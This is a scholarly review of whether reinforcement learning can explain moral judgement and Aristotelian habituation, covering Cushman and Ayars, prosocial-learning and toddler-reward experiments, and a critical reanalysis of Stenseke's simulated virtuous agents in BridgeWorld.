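Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, doubts that model-free learning can explain judgements of duty, such as the judgement that pushing the man is wrong whatever the benefits. She first distinguishes disliking an act from condemning it. In her example, Sam has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. He may now find going to cafés deeply unpleasant, but he won't think that other people do wrong by going. Similarly, the participants who fired the fake gun surely did not believe they had acted immorally.

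Ayars suggests that people also have to recognise that an act breaks a moral rule. This would complicate Cushman's theory, which was attractive partly because it needed no stored rules. Haas (2019) takes a view closer to Cushman's, arguing that general valuation mechanisms can explain evidence that others attribute to reasoning from rules.

Cushman has evidence linking aversion to judgement. People who say they would hate to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife also tend to condemn sacrificing one person to save five, even when two years separate the two questionnaires. Ayars replies that the correlation may have another cause, since someone who cares a lot about the rule against harming people might both dislike the stage stabbing and condemn the sacrifice.

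She also argues that if people condemn pushing because of what they have seen it lead to, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Yet about 90% of people condemn the push, and children do so from the age of three. Boys fight more than girls and watch more violence, so on Cushman's account men might be expected to condemn the push more than women do. In a study of 8,778 online volunteers, men condemned it slightly less. People also object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, which is an unusual way to hurt someone.

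These comparisons are fairly weak evidence, because men and women differ in many ways besides their experience of fights. Ayars also mentions that a little exposure might be enough to create the aversion, in which case almost everyone would have it. An experiment that varies people's experience would be more informative. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes four experiments on whether people learn from outcomes which decision strategy to use. According to *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, earlier studies found that people come to rely more on whichever strategy has led to better outcomes. This is an effect of reinforcement on moral decisions, as Ayars wanted, though it concerns how people decide rather than how they feel about pushing.

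Ayars also questions Cushman's explanation of why people judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. Cushman says that the goal "harm a person" has usually led to distress and scolding, while the goal "divert a train" has not. Ayars replies that he should compare harming someone on purpose with knowingly harming someone as a side effect, and the victim suffers in both cases. A child who pulls something off a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, also gets scolded. Children therefore have little reason to learn the distinction from ordinary experience.

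She does not regard any of these criticisms as "knock-down". The café example matters most for habituation. Aristotle's learner has to acquire both a dislike of wrong acts and a sense that they are wrong, and the example shows that reinforcement could produce a strong and lasting dislike without any such sense.

### Learning which choices help someone else

*Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (Lockwood, Apps and colleagues, 2016) found that people can learn by trial and error to benefit others, and that more empathic people learn faster.

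*Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* describes a typical version of the task. Participants repeatedly choose between two symbols, one of which wins points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In three conditions of 48 trials each, the points become money for the participant, money for another person, or nothing for anyone. The condition in which nobody benefits shows how well people do when they are only trying to get the task right.

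Later studies have used the task with other groups. The ageing study found that learning to help others was preserved in older people, although their reinforcement learning was otherwise worse. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, learning for others was the only kind that improved with age. Participants with more cognitive empathy did better when playing for others (correlation 0.30) but had lower learning rates (−0.26). A lower learning rate can improve performance because a learner who changes their estimate less after each result is less easily misled by one unlucky trial.

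*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* compared 28 patients with damage to that part of the brain with 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. The patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage chose less accurately when another person would benefit than when nobody would.

The task measures whether people can work out which symbol pays after the experimenter has told them who will get the money, so a selfish person who likes doing well at tests could get a high score. *Dissociating social reward learning and behavior in alcohol use disorder* paired the task with a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. How well people learned for others did not predict how prosocially they behaved, either in the laboratory or online. *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial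 people* found that the effect of being watched on prosocial learning depends on how prosocial the learner is.

### Habit or planning on another's behalf

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, asked which kind of learning people use when someone else could get hurt. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people, who tried to avoid electric shocks either for themselves or for a stranger. In each trial, the participant first chose one of two pictures, which led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and to another about 30% of the time. The participant then made a second choice in that zone, which led to a shock or no shock.

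The rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose the left picture usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner avoids the left picture next time, while a model-based learner chooses it again because the right picture usually leads to yellow.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
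|---|---|---|
| Usual zone, no shock | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
| Usual zone, shock | Switches | Switches |
| Rare zone, no shock | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Rare zone, shock | Switches | Repeats first choice |

The participants used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, but they relied more on model-free learning when choosing for the stranger. The weight on model-based learning was 0.45 for the stranger and 0.55 for themselves. The difference came from trials that ended in a shock, after which participants switched choices more often if the stranger had received it. This makes it unlikely that they were paying less attention to the stranger.

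Other experiments have not found this. In *Prosocial learning* (Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues, 2023), 36 players played to win money for themselves or for a partner who sat beside them and rated their performance. After a good result, players repeated their choice 85% of the time when playing for themselves and 81% when playing for the partner, which was not a significant difference. The partner's presence may have made them try harder.

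Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, tested 92 adults who played for themselves and for an anonymous stranger. They planned less and showed less model-free learning when playing for the stranger. They averaged 624 points for the stranger and 662 for themselves. The gap in planning was smaller among participants who generally give more weight to others' interests.

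Differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. Lockwood and colleagues used a task with shocks, in which planning did not improve results. Huang and colleagues used a game in which planning won more points, so planning less for the stranger cost the stranger money. If the result from Huang and colleagues holds up, concern for others shows partly in a willingness to think ahead for them. That fits the drill view, on which a well-trained habit should be enough, less well than it fits the view that habituation trains judgement.

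### Rewarding toddlers for helping

All these experiments started with adults or adolescents who already had some kind of moral character. *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) studied children who were just beginning to help. An adult at a desk dropped objects such as pens and paper balls, then tried and failed to reach them. Depending on their group, children who handed an object back got a cube that they could drop into a machine to make it jingle, thanks and praise, or no response.

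After a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped. The child then had nine more chances to help, but helping meant leaving an attractive musical toy. The results for the 36 children, 12 in each group, were as follows.

| Earlier response to helping | Trials on which children later helped |
|---|---|
| Toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The simplest form of reinforcement learning predicts that the rewarded children would help at least as often as the others, but they helped much less. Suppose that helping is worth 1 to a child for its own sake, the cube adds another 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the child's estimate of the value of helping starts at 1, five rewarded acts raise it to about 1.41. When the cubes stop, the estimate falls back toward 1 and is still about 1.16 after nine unrewarded acts. It never drops below 1, the value for a child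 who got no response.

Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the children came to see helping as a means to something more valuable, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. Another possibility is that the children still wanted to help but were disappointed that the cubes had stopped. The praised children kept helping after the praise stopped, which counts against this a little, though losing a cube may disappoint a child more than losing a thank-you. With only 12 children in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain.

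The effect may be limited to children who are already keen to help. Eighteen other children never reached the second part of the experiment, most of them because they would not leave their parent or never helped. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might be good for children with little inclination to help.

Related studies mostly point the same way, with one apparent exception. Warneken and Tomasello cite a 1989 experiment in which rewards reduced later helping among children aged 6 to 12, and *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (Ulber and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar effect on sharing among three-year-olds. However, *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes a study in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. It attributes the difference to the other children receiving their rewards only after they had acted. That does not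 quite fit the toddlers, since the adult held out the cube while reaching for the dropped object. A simpler explanation is that the promise study measured helping while a reward was on offer, and the others measured it after the rewards had stopped.

Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the toddler experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This measure can miss a partial decline, because ten of the twelve rewarded toddlers in the original study also kept helping to some extent. Warneken and Tomasello based their prediction that praise would do no harm partly on a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, which covers rewards and motivation in general, not helping specifically.

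### Where the motive comes from

If rewards can weaken a motive to help, the motive must have existed before the rewards. Infants help strangers at 14 months, when they have had little time to learn this from rewards. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that unrewarded helping did not decline significantly over repeated trials, though it should have declined if only outside rewards kept it going. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues, 2026) found that toddlers showed more happiness after giving than after receiving, and more when giving to someone else than to themselves.

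A toddler's enjoyment of sharing looks like the pleasure in good acts that Aristotle treats as a sign of character, but the toddler is closer to his naturally bold person, who has a good tendency without the judgement to guide it. The pleasure may also come partly from experience. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that current theorists emphasise that one-year-olds' enjoyment of helping draws on earlier good experiences with other people.

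People also learn from example. In three studies, *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* found that people became more or less empathic after watching how a stranger reacted to someone else's pain. Those whose empathy increased were also more willing to give up time to help. The same process can make people better or worse, as Aristotle said of playing the lyre.

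The evidence supports a role for reinforcement in shaping prosocial acts, and it gives some reason to think that material rewards can weaken the motive behind them. But Aristotle's claim is about a much longer process, from the first practice of a virtue to a settled character, and none of these experiments follows a person through it. The toddlers helped five times before the test began, and the shock experiment took three and a half hours. Cushman's questionnaires were given two years apart, but they show only that an aversion and a judgement go together over time, not how either one formed. To test habituation, researchers would have to follow the same children for years, record what they practised and why, and then see how they acted in unfamiliar situations. The situations need to be unfamiliar because early learning can be narrow. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that 16-month-olds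 who see someone help become more helpful themselves, but only in the same kind of task.

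## Eudaimonia as a reward: how Stenseke's virtuous agents work

In a simulation, a researcher can record everything an agent does in its life and every reward that follows, which is hardly possible with a child. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, set out a design for a machine that could learn virtues. He calls it an artificial virtuous agent, meaning an artificial agent that acts from modelled virtues. He noted that a survey of more than 50 machine-ethics programs had found none focused mainly on virtue ethics. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, placed simplified agents of this kind in a simulated world where they have to avoid starving and drowning.

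### The six components

The general model has six components, which work one after another. Suppose an agent sees someone struggling in a river.

1. The *input network* classifies the situation and passes it to the virtue that applies, which here is courage.
2. The *virtue network* for courage weighs the danger and settles on an act.
3. The *action output* carries out the act, so the agent jumps in.
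4. The *outcome network* classifies what happened. Say the swimmer survived and thanked the agent.
5. The *eudaimonic reward system* works out whether this outcome gave the agent more or less of what it strives for.
6. The *phronetic learning system*, which Stenseke names after *phronesis*, reinforces the virtue behind the act if the agent gained and punishes it if the agent lost.

A "network" can be anything from a single unit to a large neural network. In the simplest case a virtue is one unit that multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$ and compares the result with a threshold $\psi$:

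$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } wx \ge \psi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An output of 1 means the agent acts, and 0 means it doesn't. Learning changes $w$. So an agent's courage is a number in the program that anyone can look up.

Stenseke spreads practical wisdom (phronesis) over several components. The input network supplies "understanding of situation", the outcome network supplies "understanding of outcome", and phronesis in general is whatever the agent learns from experience. This definition is much looser than Aristotle's, which is the ability to deliberate well about the good life. In a note to the 2021 paper, Stenseke adds that what his agents know is closer to *techne*, Aristotle's word for craft knowledge, than to theoretical knowledge. That description is sensible, but Aristotle carefully separated practical wisdom from craft.

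Two virtues sometimes conflict, as when keeping quiet would be compassionate but sharing a painful truth would be honest. Stenseke doesn't see such conflicts as a serious problem. He suggests that the agent could follow the stronger virtue, a fixed ranking, or an input network trained on labelled examples. The first option is crude, because an agent with compassion at 0.6 and honesty at 0.4 would keep quiet every time, whether the truth concerned an ugly haircut or a lump that a doctor should examine.

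### E-type and e-value

The fifth component needs a definition of eudaimonia that a program can use. Stenseke divides the concept in two. The eudaimonic type, or *e-type*, is the value or goal that the agent strives for. The eudaimonic value, or *e-value*, measures how much of it the agent has obtained. An agent's e-type might be "gain praise and avoid blame", and its e-value would then rise with each word of praise and fall with each word of blame. An e-type can be anything that the program can measure and that the agent's own acts can raise or lower.

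Stenseke prefers using eudaimonia as a reward to copying good people, on which Berberich and Diepold rely heavily. People disagree about who is good, and if virtues are simply the traits of virtuous people, the definition is circular. If eudaimonia means "increase moral good X", then the virtues are the traits that help an agent increase X. He leaves X open on purpose and calls eudaimonia a "functional placeholder". A companion robot for the elderly and a self-driving car do different jobs, so they may need different goals and different virtues.

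Formally, an artificial virtuous agent is a tuple $\langle S, A, \Phi, P, \gamma \rangle$. $S$, $A$ and $\gamma$ are the states, acts and discount factor of any reinforcement learner, and $P$ gives the probability that an act leads from one state to another. $\Phi_a(s,s')$ is the eudaimonic reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by act $a$. The best policy has the highest expected discounted sum of these rewards, which is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning with $\Phi$ in place of $r$. Stenseke points out that this formal version hides the input and outcome networks, because it takes the states and rewards as given, whereas the full model has to interpret what is happening. He suggests that a partially observable version, in which the agent has to infer the state from incomplete evidence, could bring this interpretation back in.

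The agent learns how to reach the goal its e-type specifies, but not which goals to pursue. Stenseke illustrates the difference with Ewa, who pursues fame and fortune until a wise elder persuades her that this pursuit is depriving her of love and friendship. He considers letting machines revise their goals in this way but advises caution, since their values could drift away from human ones. His caution is reasonable on safety grounds, but it leaves the agent with something like Aristotle's cleverness, the skill of reaching any goal, and the designer has to supply a good one.

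### Is eudaimonia something that virtue produces?

Aristotle would have objected to e-value because he took eudaimonia to consist in virtuous activity. For him, a generous act is part of living well, not a way to get a separate reward, as work is a way to earn a wage. Most of us would take the wage without the work if we could. Similarly, an agent that strives for praise would do just as well with a recording of applause if its outcome network couldn't distinguish the recording from real praise, and it would then have no reason to be generous.

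Stenseke comes close to this point when he describes Aristotle's good life as fulfilling one's function through virtuous living. He compares human virtues with the sharpness and durability that let a knife cut well. But although we can explain what cutting is without mentioning sharpness, on Aristotle's view we can't explain what living well is without mentioning virtue, so there is no independent X for the virtues to increase.

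In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) considers the complaint that his versions of virtue, eudaimonia and phronesis don't resemble the human qualities that inspired them. He replies that the model only has to work functionally. He offers it as an adaptable blueprint for agents that can fill morally significant roles in human practices, not as a recipe for artificial humans. He says from the start that artificial virtue is possible only if we give up trying to capture the full depth of a theory about humans. On this view, e-value has to serve only one of eudaimonia's functions, which is to give the virtues a direction and a standard for improvement.

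That is a good defence of the design as engineering. But defending it this way means accepting Aristotle's point, so a high e-value can't be evidence that an agent is living well in his sense.

Aristotle's objection applies when the reward is an independent good, so a designer could try to avoid it by rewarding virtuous acts themselves. E-value would then be a count of virtuous acts, which is closer to Aristotle. But the designer would need to know beforehand which acts are virtuous. Stenseke introduced eudaimonia to explain the virtues in terms of something else, and with this reward the explanation would be circular again.

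Stenseke contrasts his model, in which the e-type shapes the virtues, with Berberich and Diepold's proposal, in which virtues such as prudence, temperance and gentleness shape the reward function. Their order is more Aristotelian because it makes what counts as living well depend on character, but Stenseke's has the advantage that it can be programmed.

Other designs don't measure how well the agent itself is doing. Stenseke discusses Howard and Muntean's plan to evolve populations of neural networks and keep those that solve enough moral problems. He considers it infeasible because the search would be endless. He also describes an automated vehicle by Thornton and colleagues that weighs its costs and rules according to its social role, so that an ambulance with a dying passenger may run a red light. That design is much easier to build, but the vehicle doesn't learn its priorities, so it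 has nothing that corresponds to habituation.

### Life in BridgeWorld

Stenseke built BridgeWorld, a simulation of 100 agents on five islands, to test his model. The agents live on the central island, and a bridge leads to each of the other four. Food grows on only one of the outer islands at a time, and its location changes every fourth day.

On a typical day, an agent that doesn't know where the food is can ask a randomly chosen agent, which may tell the truth or lie. It then crosses a bridge and may fall into the water. If it falls, it calls for help, and the others who crossed the same bridge that day decide one at a time whether to attempt a rescue. If it reaches the right island, it collects food and walks home with no risk of falling. In the evening it can beg from one randomly chosen agent, and then it eats. An agent with less than 1 unit of energy at mealtime starves.

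| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy reserve at the start | 5 |
| Maximum reserve | 10 |
| Energy from one day's food | 1.25 |
| Energy eaten per day | 1 |
| Days between moves of the food | 4 |
| Chance of falling on the way out | 0.1 |
| Begging threshold | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 |
| Chance that a replacement for a dead agent is a mutant | 0.05 |

Stenseke adjusted the food value and the chance of falling until starvation and drowning were about equally common. These settings make honest directions valuable. An agent that never asks the way picks an island at random each day until it finds the food, then returns there until the food moves. It needs 4 units of food every four days but finds food on only about 1.95 of those days, gaining 2.4 units. If every agent knew the right island from the second day on, they would find food on an average of 3.25 days out of four and gain 4.06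 units, just enough to live on.

The dilemmas differ in what the deciding agent can lose. It loses nothing by telling the truth, loses food by giving it away, and may die attempting a rescue. Refusing never harms it directly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner could find that cooperation benefits it because its partner copies its last move. In BridgeWorld, each agent approaches others at random and the rules include no memory of who helped whom, so nobody retaliates. If everyone refuses, everyone suffers later, which is why Stenseke calls it a tragedy of the commons.

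### Three virtues on a scale from −1 to +1

Each agent has a number for each of three virtues, where −1 is the vice of deficiency and +1 is the vice of excess.

| Virtue | At −1 | At +1 | What the number decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courage | Cowardice | Recklessness | The agent attempts a rescue if its courage is above the stream level |
| Generosity | Selfishness | Selflessness | The agent gives to a beggar if its generosity is above 0 |
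| Honesty | Deceitfulness | Truthfulness | Above 0 the agent tells what it knows, and below 0 it lies |

Of the three virtues, courage best models the mean, because only courage responds to danger. The danger is measured by the stream level, a random number between −1 and +1 drawn for each agent that falls in. To decide whether a rescue succeeds, the program draws a second random number from the same range. If it is higher than the stream level, both agents live, and otherwise both drown.

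From these rules we can work out how brave an agent should be. At stream level $s$ a rescue succeeds with probability $(1-s)/2$ and saves two lives, so an attempt leaves $1-s$ agents alive on average. If nobody tries, the agent on the bridge survives and the one in the water dies, which leaves 1. An attempt is therefore better for the pair when $s$ is below 0. Averaged over all streams, an agent with courage $c$ leaves

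$$1.25 - \frac{c^2}{4}$$

of the two alive. That is 1.25 at a courage of 0, and 1 at either extreme. An agent that attempts every rescue does no better for the pair than one that never helps at all. BridgeWorld therefore has a real mean of courage, although it lies exactly halfway between the vices only because both random numbers have the same symmetrical range. Aristotle's trainer, who had to feed both Milo and a beginner, had no such luck.

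The rule for generosity is cruder. An agent with generosity above 0 gives 1.25 units to anyone who begs, however little it has itself, so a generosity of 0.05 leads to the same gift as 0.95. An agent with 2 units left gives away 1.25, has only 0.75 when it next eats, and starves. The rule therefore can't represent Aristotle's generous person, who gives the right amount to the right people.

Honesty has the same problem. Too much of it does no harm in BridgeWorld, because agents lose nothing by telling the truth. Stenseke admits that his definition is unconventional, since Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement. He also grants that honesty could be called "simply good" in this world, in which case it isn't a mean.

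Stenseke wrote two further effects of generosity into the rules by hand. An agent asks for directions only if its generosity is below 0.5, and generosity also enters the formula for begging, seemingly because a selfless agent doesn't like to bother others. But the agent never learns this reluctance, and it can be harmful. An agent that becomes very generous with food stops asking the way and goes back to guessing between four islands. If all the agents became that generous, nobody would ask, and they could no longer practise honesty.

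### How praise and self-interest change the agents

The agents begin with random virtues and an e-value of 0, and all agents in a run share the same e-type. Stenseke defines two e-types in detail. The selfish e-type rewards whatever benefits the agent. He includes it only for comparison and calls it "a rather inappropriate conception of eudaimonia". The praise/blame e-type rewards acts that other agents praise and punishes acts that they blame. He chose it because people use praise and blame to hold one another responsible and discourage freeloaders.

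| Act | Selfish e-type | Praise/blame e-type |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting a rescue | e-value falls | e-value rises |
| Ignoring a call for help | e-value rises | e-value falls |
| Giving food | e-value falls | e-value rises |
| Refusing food | e-value rises | e-value falls |
| Telling the truth | no change | e-value rises |
| Lying | no change | e-value falls |

For rescues and gifts, one e-type is the other with the signs reversed. Agents also praise a rescue whether the stream was gentle or nearly impossible, so the reward keeps pushing courage past 0, the value that would save the most lives, toward recklessness. A rescuer that fails drowns, so no surviving agent learns from a failed rescue.

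After each response to a request, the learning system changes the relevant virtue by the learning rate, 0.1. Stenseke also feeds the size of the event, such as the stream level, into the learning function, but doesn't explain what it does there. The following example leaves this input out and assumes that a virtue stops changing when it reaches −1 or +1.

Suppose an agent starts with a generosity of 0.25 and has the praise/blame e-type. Each gift earns praise and raises its generosity by 0.1, so it reaches +1 after eight gifts. It stops asking for directions after the third, at 0.55. With the selfish e-type, the same agent also starts by giving, but each gift lowers its e-value and reduces its generosity by 0.1. After three gifts its generosity is −0.05, and it refuses from then on. Each refusal raises its e-value and reduces its generosity by another 0.1, so it reaches −1 after ten refusals.

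This resembles habituation quite well in one respect. The praised agent gives to every beggar from the first day, but practice makes its tendency to give firmer. Three punished gifts are enough to turn the agent against giving when the tendency is at 0.25, while it takes at least ten when the tendency is at +1.

The rule is simpler than Q-learning because it has no term for future rewards. Stenseke states the goal as the highest total e-value over time, but the update depends only on whether the last act raised or lowered e-value. For example, a selfish agent that refuses a beggar today can't take into account that it may itself be hungry next week.

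It's also unclear what the praised agent is acting for. Stenseke defines the e-type as what an agent strives for, so this agent gives food to gain praise, and Aristotle would say that it acts for an ulterior reason. But when a beggar approaches, the program only checks whether generosity is above 0. Earlier praise explains that value, but praise plays no part in the decision itself, and nothing in the program represents concern for the beggar.

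### Copying exemplars and inheriting virtues

In some runs the agents can also learn from exemplars. The program pairs each agent with another at random. If both have the same e-type and the second has a higher e-value, the first copies all of the second's virtues. Since all agents in a run have the same e-type, only the e-values determine whether an agent copies its partner, so a selfish agent learns from a more successful selfish agent.

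E-value is a running total, so it partly reflects opportunity. An agent that beggars often approach collects more praise than an equally generous one that they rarely approach. Stenseke anticipated this problem of moral luck in 2021 and suggested extra conditions, such as requiring an e-value too high to be due to luck. BridgeWorld uses only the two basic conditions. Copying is also far quicker than anything Aristotle had in mind, because a coward can become brave in one step without facing any danger.

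When an agent dies, the program replaces it to keep the population at 100. With a probability of 0.95, the new agent's virtues are the average of those of two other agents chosen at random, so parents with courage of 0.6 and −0.2 have a child with courage of 0.2. Otherwise it is a mutant with random virtues. Children inherit whatever their parents have learned, so an agent can start life generous because its parents received praise. Aristotle argued that nobody has the virtues by nature, so he would not have recognised this as acquiring a virtue.

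Inheritance affects the population even when no agent learns. Agents that attempt dangerous rescues die more often, so they have fewer chances to become parents. If a population's average courage changes over 1,000 days, the cause could be practice, copying or natural selection, and only practice is habituation. Stenseke ran a version without learning to isolate the effect of inheritance.

### Where the published rules conflict

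Anyone who tried to rebuild BridgeWorld from the 2022 paper would have to make some guesses. The formula for begging is

$$BF = \left(1 - \frac{R}{MR}\right)\left(\frac{\text{generosity} + 1}{2}\right)$$

where $R$ is the agent's reserve and $MR$ is the maximum reserve. The agent begs if $BF$ is above 0.2. Stenseke explains that hungrier and more selfish agents beg more, but the formula makes generous agents beg more. With a reserve of 5, an agent with a generosity of 0.5 scores 0.375 and begs, while one with −0.5 scores 0.125 and doesn't. Replacing "generosity + 1" with "1 − generosity" would make the formula match the explanation.

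This could matter a good deal. With the printed formula, an agent whose generosity is below −0.6 never begs, even when its reserve is empty. A fully selfless agent begs whenever its reserve is below 8, and everyone in a selfless population gives, so food would constantly change hands and an agent that several others approached on one evening could starve. With the corrected formula, agents with generosity above 0.6 never beg, so a population that had learned to be very generous would share almost nothing. (Another rule has a gift raising the giver's reserve and lowering the beggar's, which is surely a misprint, since the payoffs elsewhere in the paper are the right way round.)

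As Stenseke words it, the update rule can move courage in the wrong direction. When an act raises e-value, the learning system increases the virtue if it is positive and decreases it if it is negative, and when e-value falls, it does the reverse. This works for generosity and honesty, because an agent gives or tells the truth only when the virtue's value is positive. But an agent with a courage of −0.2 will still attempt a rescue when the stream level is −0.6. If it succeeds and is praised, the rule as written lowers its courage to −0.3. Similarly, an agent with a courage of 0.3 that is blamed for refusing to enter a stream of 0.7 has its courage lowered to 0.2. The learning function also takes the act as an input, so the program may well do what one would expect and move courage toward acts that raise e-value and away from acts that lower it.

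Stenseke announces three e-types but describes only two. The third, a hybrid he labels selfish/selfless, has the lowest death rate in the results, but he doesn't define it there or in his thesis's summary of the experiment. In 2021 he had sketched a selfish e-type that rewards an agent for having a resource and a selfless one that rewards it for giving the resource away, but he didn't explain how to combine them.

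Adding up both agents' gains and losses wouldn't work for food, because a gift moves 1.25 from one agent to the other and the total is 0. The hybrid must weigh the two sides in some other way, perhaps by rewarding gifts only from agents with food to spare. It might also use the size of the event to reward rescues in low streams and punish them in high ones, which would explain why the learning function receives that number. These are guesses, but Stenseke offers the software on request, and the code should show what his most successful agents were rewarded for.

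## What the BridgeWorld experiments found

Stenseke ran BridgeWorld under seven conditions. He tested each of his three e-types with and without learning from exemplars, plus a baseline in which agents had no e-type and didn't learn. Each run put 100 agents under the same condition for 1,000 days. He ran each condition ten times and compared how often agents died. Agents with the hybrid selfish/selfless e-type died least often. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, which he found somewhat unexpected.

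### Death rates in the seven conditions

Stenseke calculates the death rate by dividing total deaths by the number of days and then by 5, a factor that only makes his graphs easier to compare. The last column below shows deaths per day, which is his rate multiplied by 5. The standard deviation measures how much the ten runs differed.

| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per day |
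|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 |
| Praise/blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 |

With nine deaths a day among 100 agents, the average agent in the best condition lived about 11 days, compared with about five in the worst.

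Stenseke reports no significance tests, but his means and standard deviations are enough for one. Welch's t-test suits these data because it allows one group to vary much more than the other. It divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference. For no learning against praise/blame, this gives

$$t = \frac{2.452 - 2.218}{\sqrt{0.508^2/10 + 0.042^2/10}} \approx 1.5$$

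With these groups, $t$ would have to reach about 2.3 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The data are compatible with praise and blame saving three lives a day, but also with their causing slightly less than one death a day. So it isn't clear that the praised agents did better than agents that never learned.

The selfish/selfless agents clearly did better than the no-learning baseline, with a $t$ of about 3.8, which would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. The selfish agents did worse than the baseline, with a $t$ of about 3.2.

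The standard deviation in death rate across runs was about 12 times as large without learning as with praise/blame. Without learning, a population's death rate depended heavily on which random agents it started with and which happened to survive. With a reward, ten different starting populations ended up with almost the same death rate. This is good evidence that the rewards shaped the populations reliably, even where they didn't clearly improve them.

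These death rates are averages over the whole run, so they include the early days, before the agents had learned much. For example, a population with a rate of 2.5 for the first 100 days and 1.77 for the other 900 would average 1.843, the same as the selfish/selfless agents. Stenseke did not add a test period with learning switched off.

### Why praise did so little good

Stenseke attributes this partly to praise promoting "sacrificial recklessness and selflessness in a relatively ruthless environment". Among agents that don't learn, selection removes the most self-sacrificing ones. After 1,000 days without learning, courage averaged −0.45 and generosity −0.28 in the run he plotted.

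We can calculate from his rules how many deaths recklessness causes, although he doesn't do so himself. If all the agents share the same courage $c$, then on average $1.25 - c^2/4$ of the two agents involved in a fall survive and $0.75 + c^2/4$ die.

A hundred agents cross a bridge each day, and each has a 0.1 chance of falling, so there are about ten falls a day.

| Shared courage | What happens after ten falls | Deaths per day | On Stenseke's scale |
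|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nobody attempts a rescue, so all ten drown | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0 | Five refusals cost 5 lives, and five attempts in gentler streams cost 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| +1 | Ten attempts, of which five fail and drown two agents each | 10 | 2.0 |

The praise/blame reward pushes courage toward +1. Agents that reach +1 lose 2.0 on Stenseke's scale to the water alone, so they couldn't do better than 2.0 even if none of them starved. The selfish/selfless agents scored 1.843.

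This suggests that praise worked well for food. The praise/blame agents scored 2.218, so if drowning accounts for 2.0, only about one agent a day starved. The selfish agents lost at least five a day to hunger, because drowning can't explain more than ten of their 15 deaths. Compared with selfishness, then, praise probably saved lives by encouraging agents to share food and give honest directions. Its effect on rescues saved nobody, because ten agents a day still died, now through recklessness.

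Stenseke blames selflessness as well as recklessness, but hunger seems to have been a small part of the problem, perhaps partly because the agents' lives were so short. Agents started with enough food for five days and, in the praise/blame runs, lived for about nine. A habit of giving away too much food might do more damage if agents lived long enough to run out.

The calculation also casts doubt on BridgeWorld's balance. Stenseke meant starvation and drowning to be equally common, but an average of at least 7.5 agents a day drown, however courageous they are. That leaves at most 4.8 starvation deaths a day without learning, 3.6 with praise/blame and 1.7 with the selfish/selfless e-type. Drowning was therefore the greater danger in those runs, which made courage matter more than the other virtues.

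### A group is as brave as its boldest member

Agents in the simulation differ in courage. The program keeps checking agents until it finds one willing to help, so somebody attempts a rescue whenever the boldest agent's courage exceeds the stream level. To calculate expected deaths for a mixed group, we therefore have to use the courage of its boldest member in the formula, not the average.

At the start of a run, courage is random and averages about 0, which would be perfect if every agent had that value. But with about 25 agents on each bridge, the boldest usually has a courage above 0.9, and the group loses about 0.96 lives per fall, which is nearly as bad as full recklessness. Similarly, the average courage of −0.45 without learning doesn't mean that those agents left most swimmers to drown. Mutants with random courage kept joining the population, and a single bold one could attempt the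 rescues that its cautious neighbours refused.

A population therefore has to remove or change its reckless members to reach the low death rate that goes with moderate courage. Changing its average courage isn't enough. The range of 7.5 to 10 drownings a day still holds for mixed groups, because the boldest member's courage also lies between −1 and +1.

### When exemplars made things worse

Copying exemplars helped only the selfish/selfless agents, and only slightly, saving about one life every five days. It led to one more death every three days among the praise/blame agents and about five more every day among the selfish agents. Stenseke observes that copying seemed to stabilise the selfish/selfless agents but made the virtues of the praise/blame agents fluctuate more. He doesn't explain why the selfish agents did so much worse.

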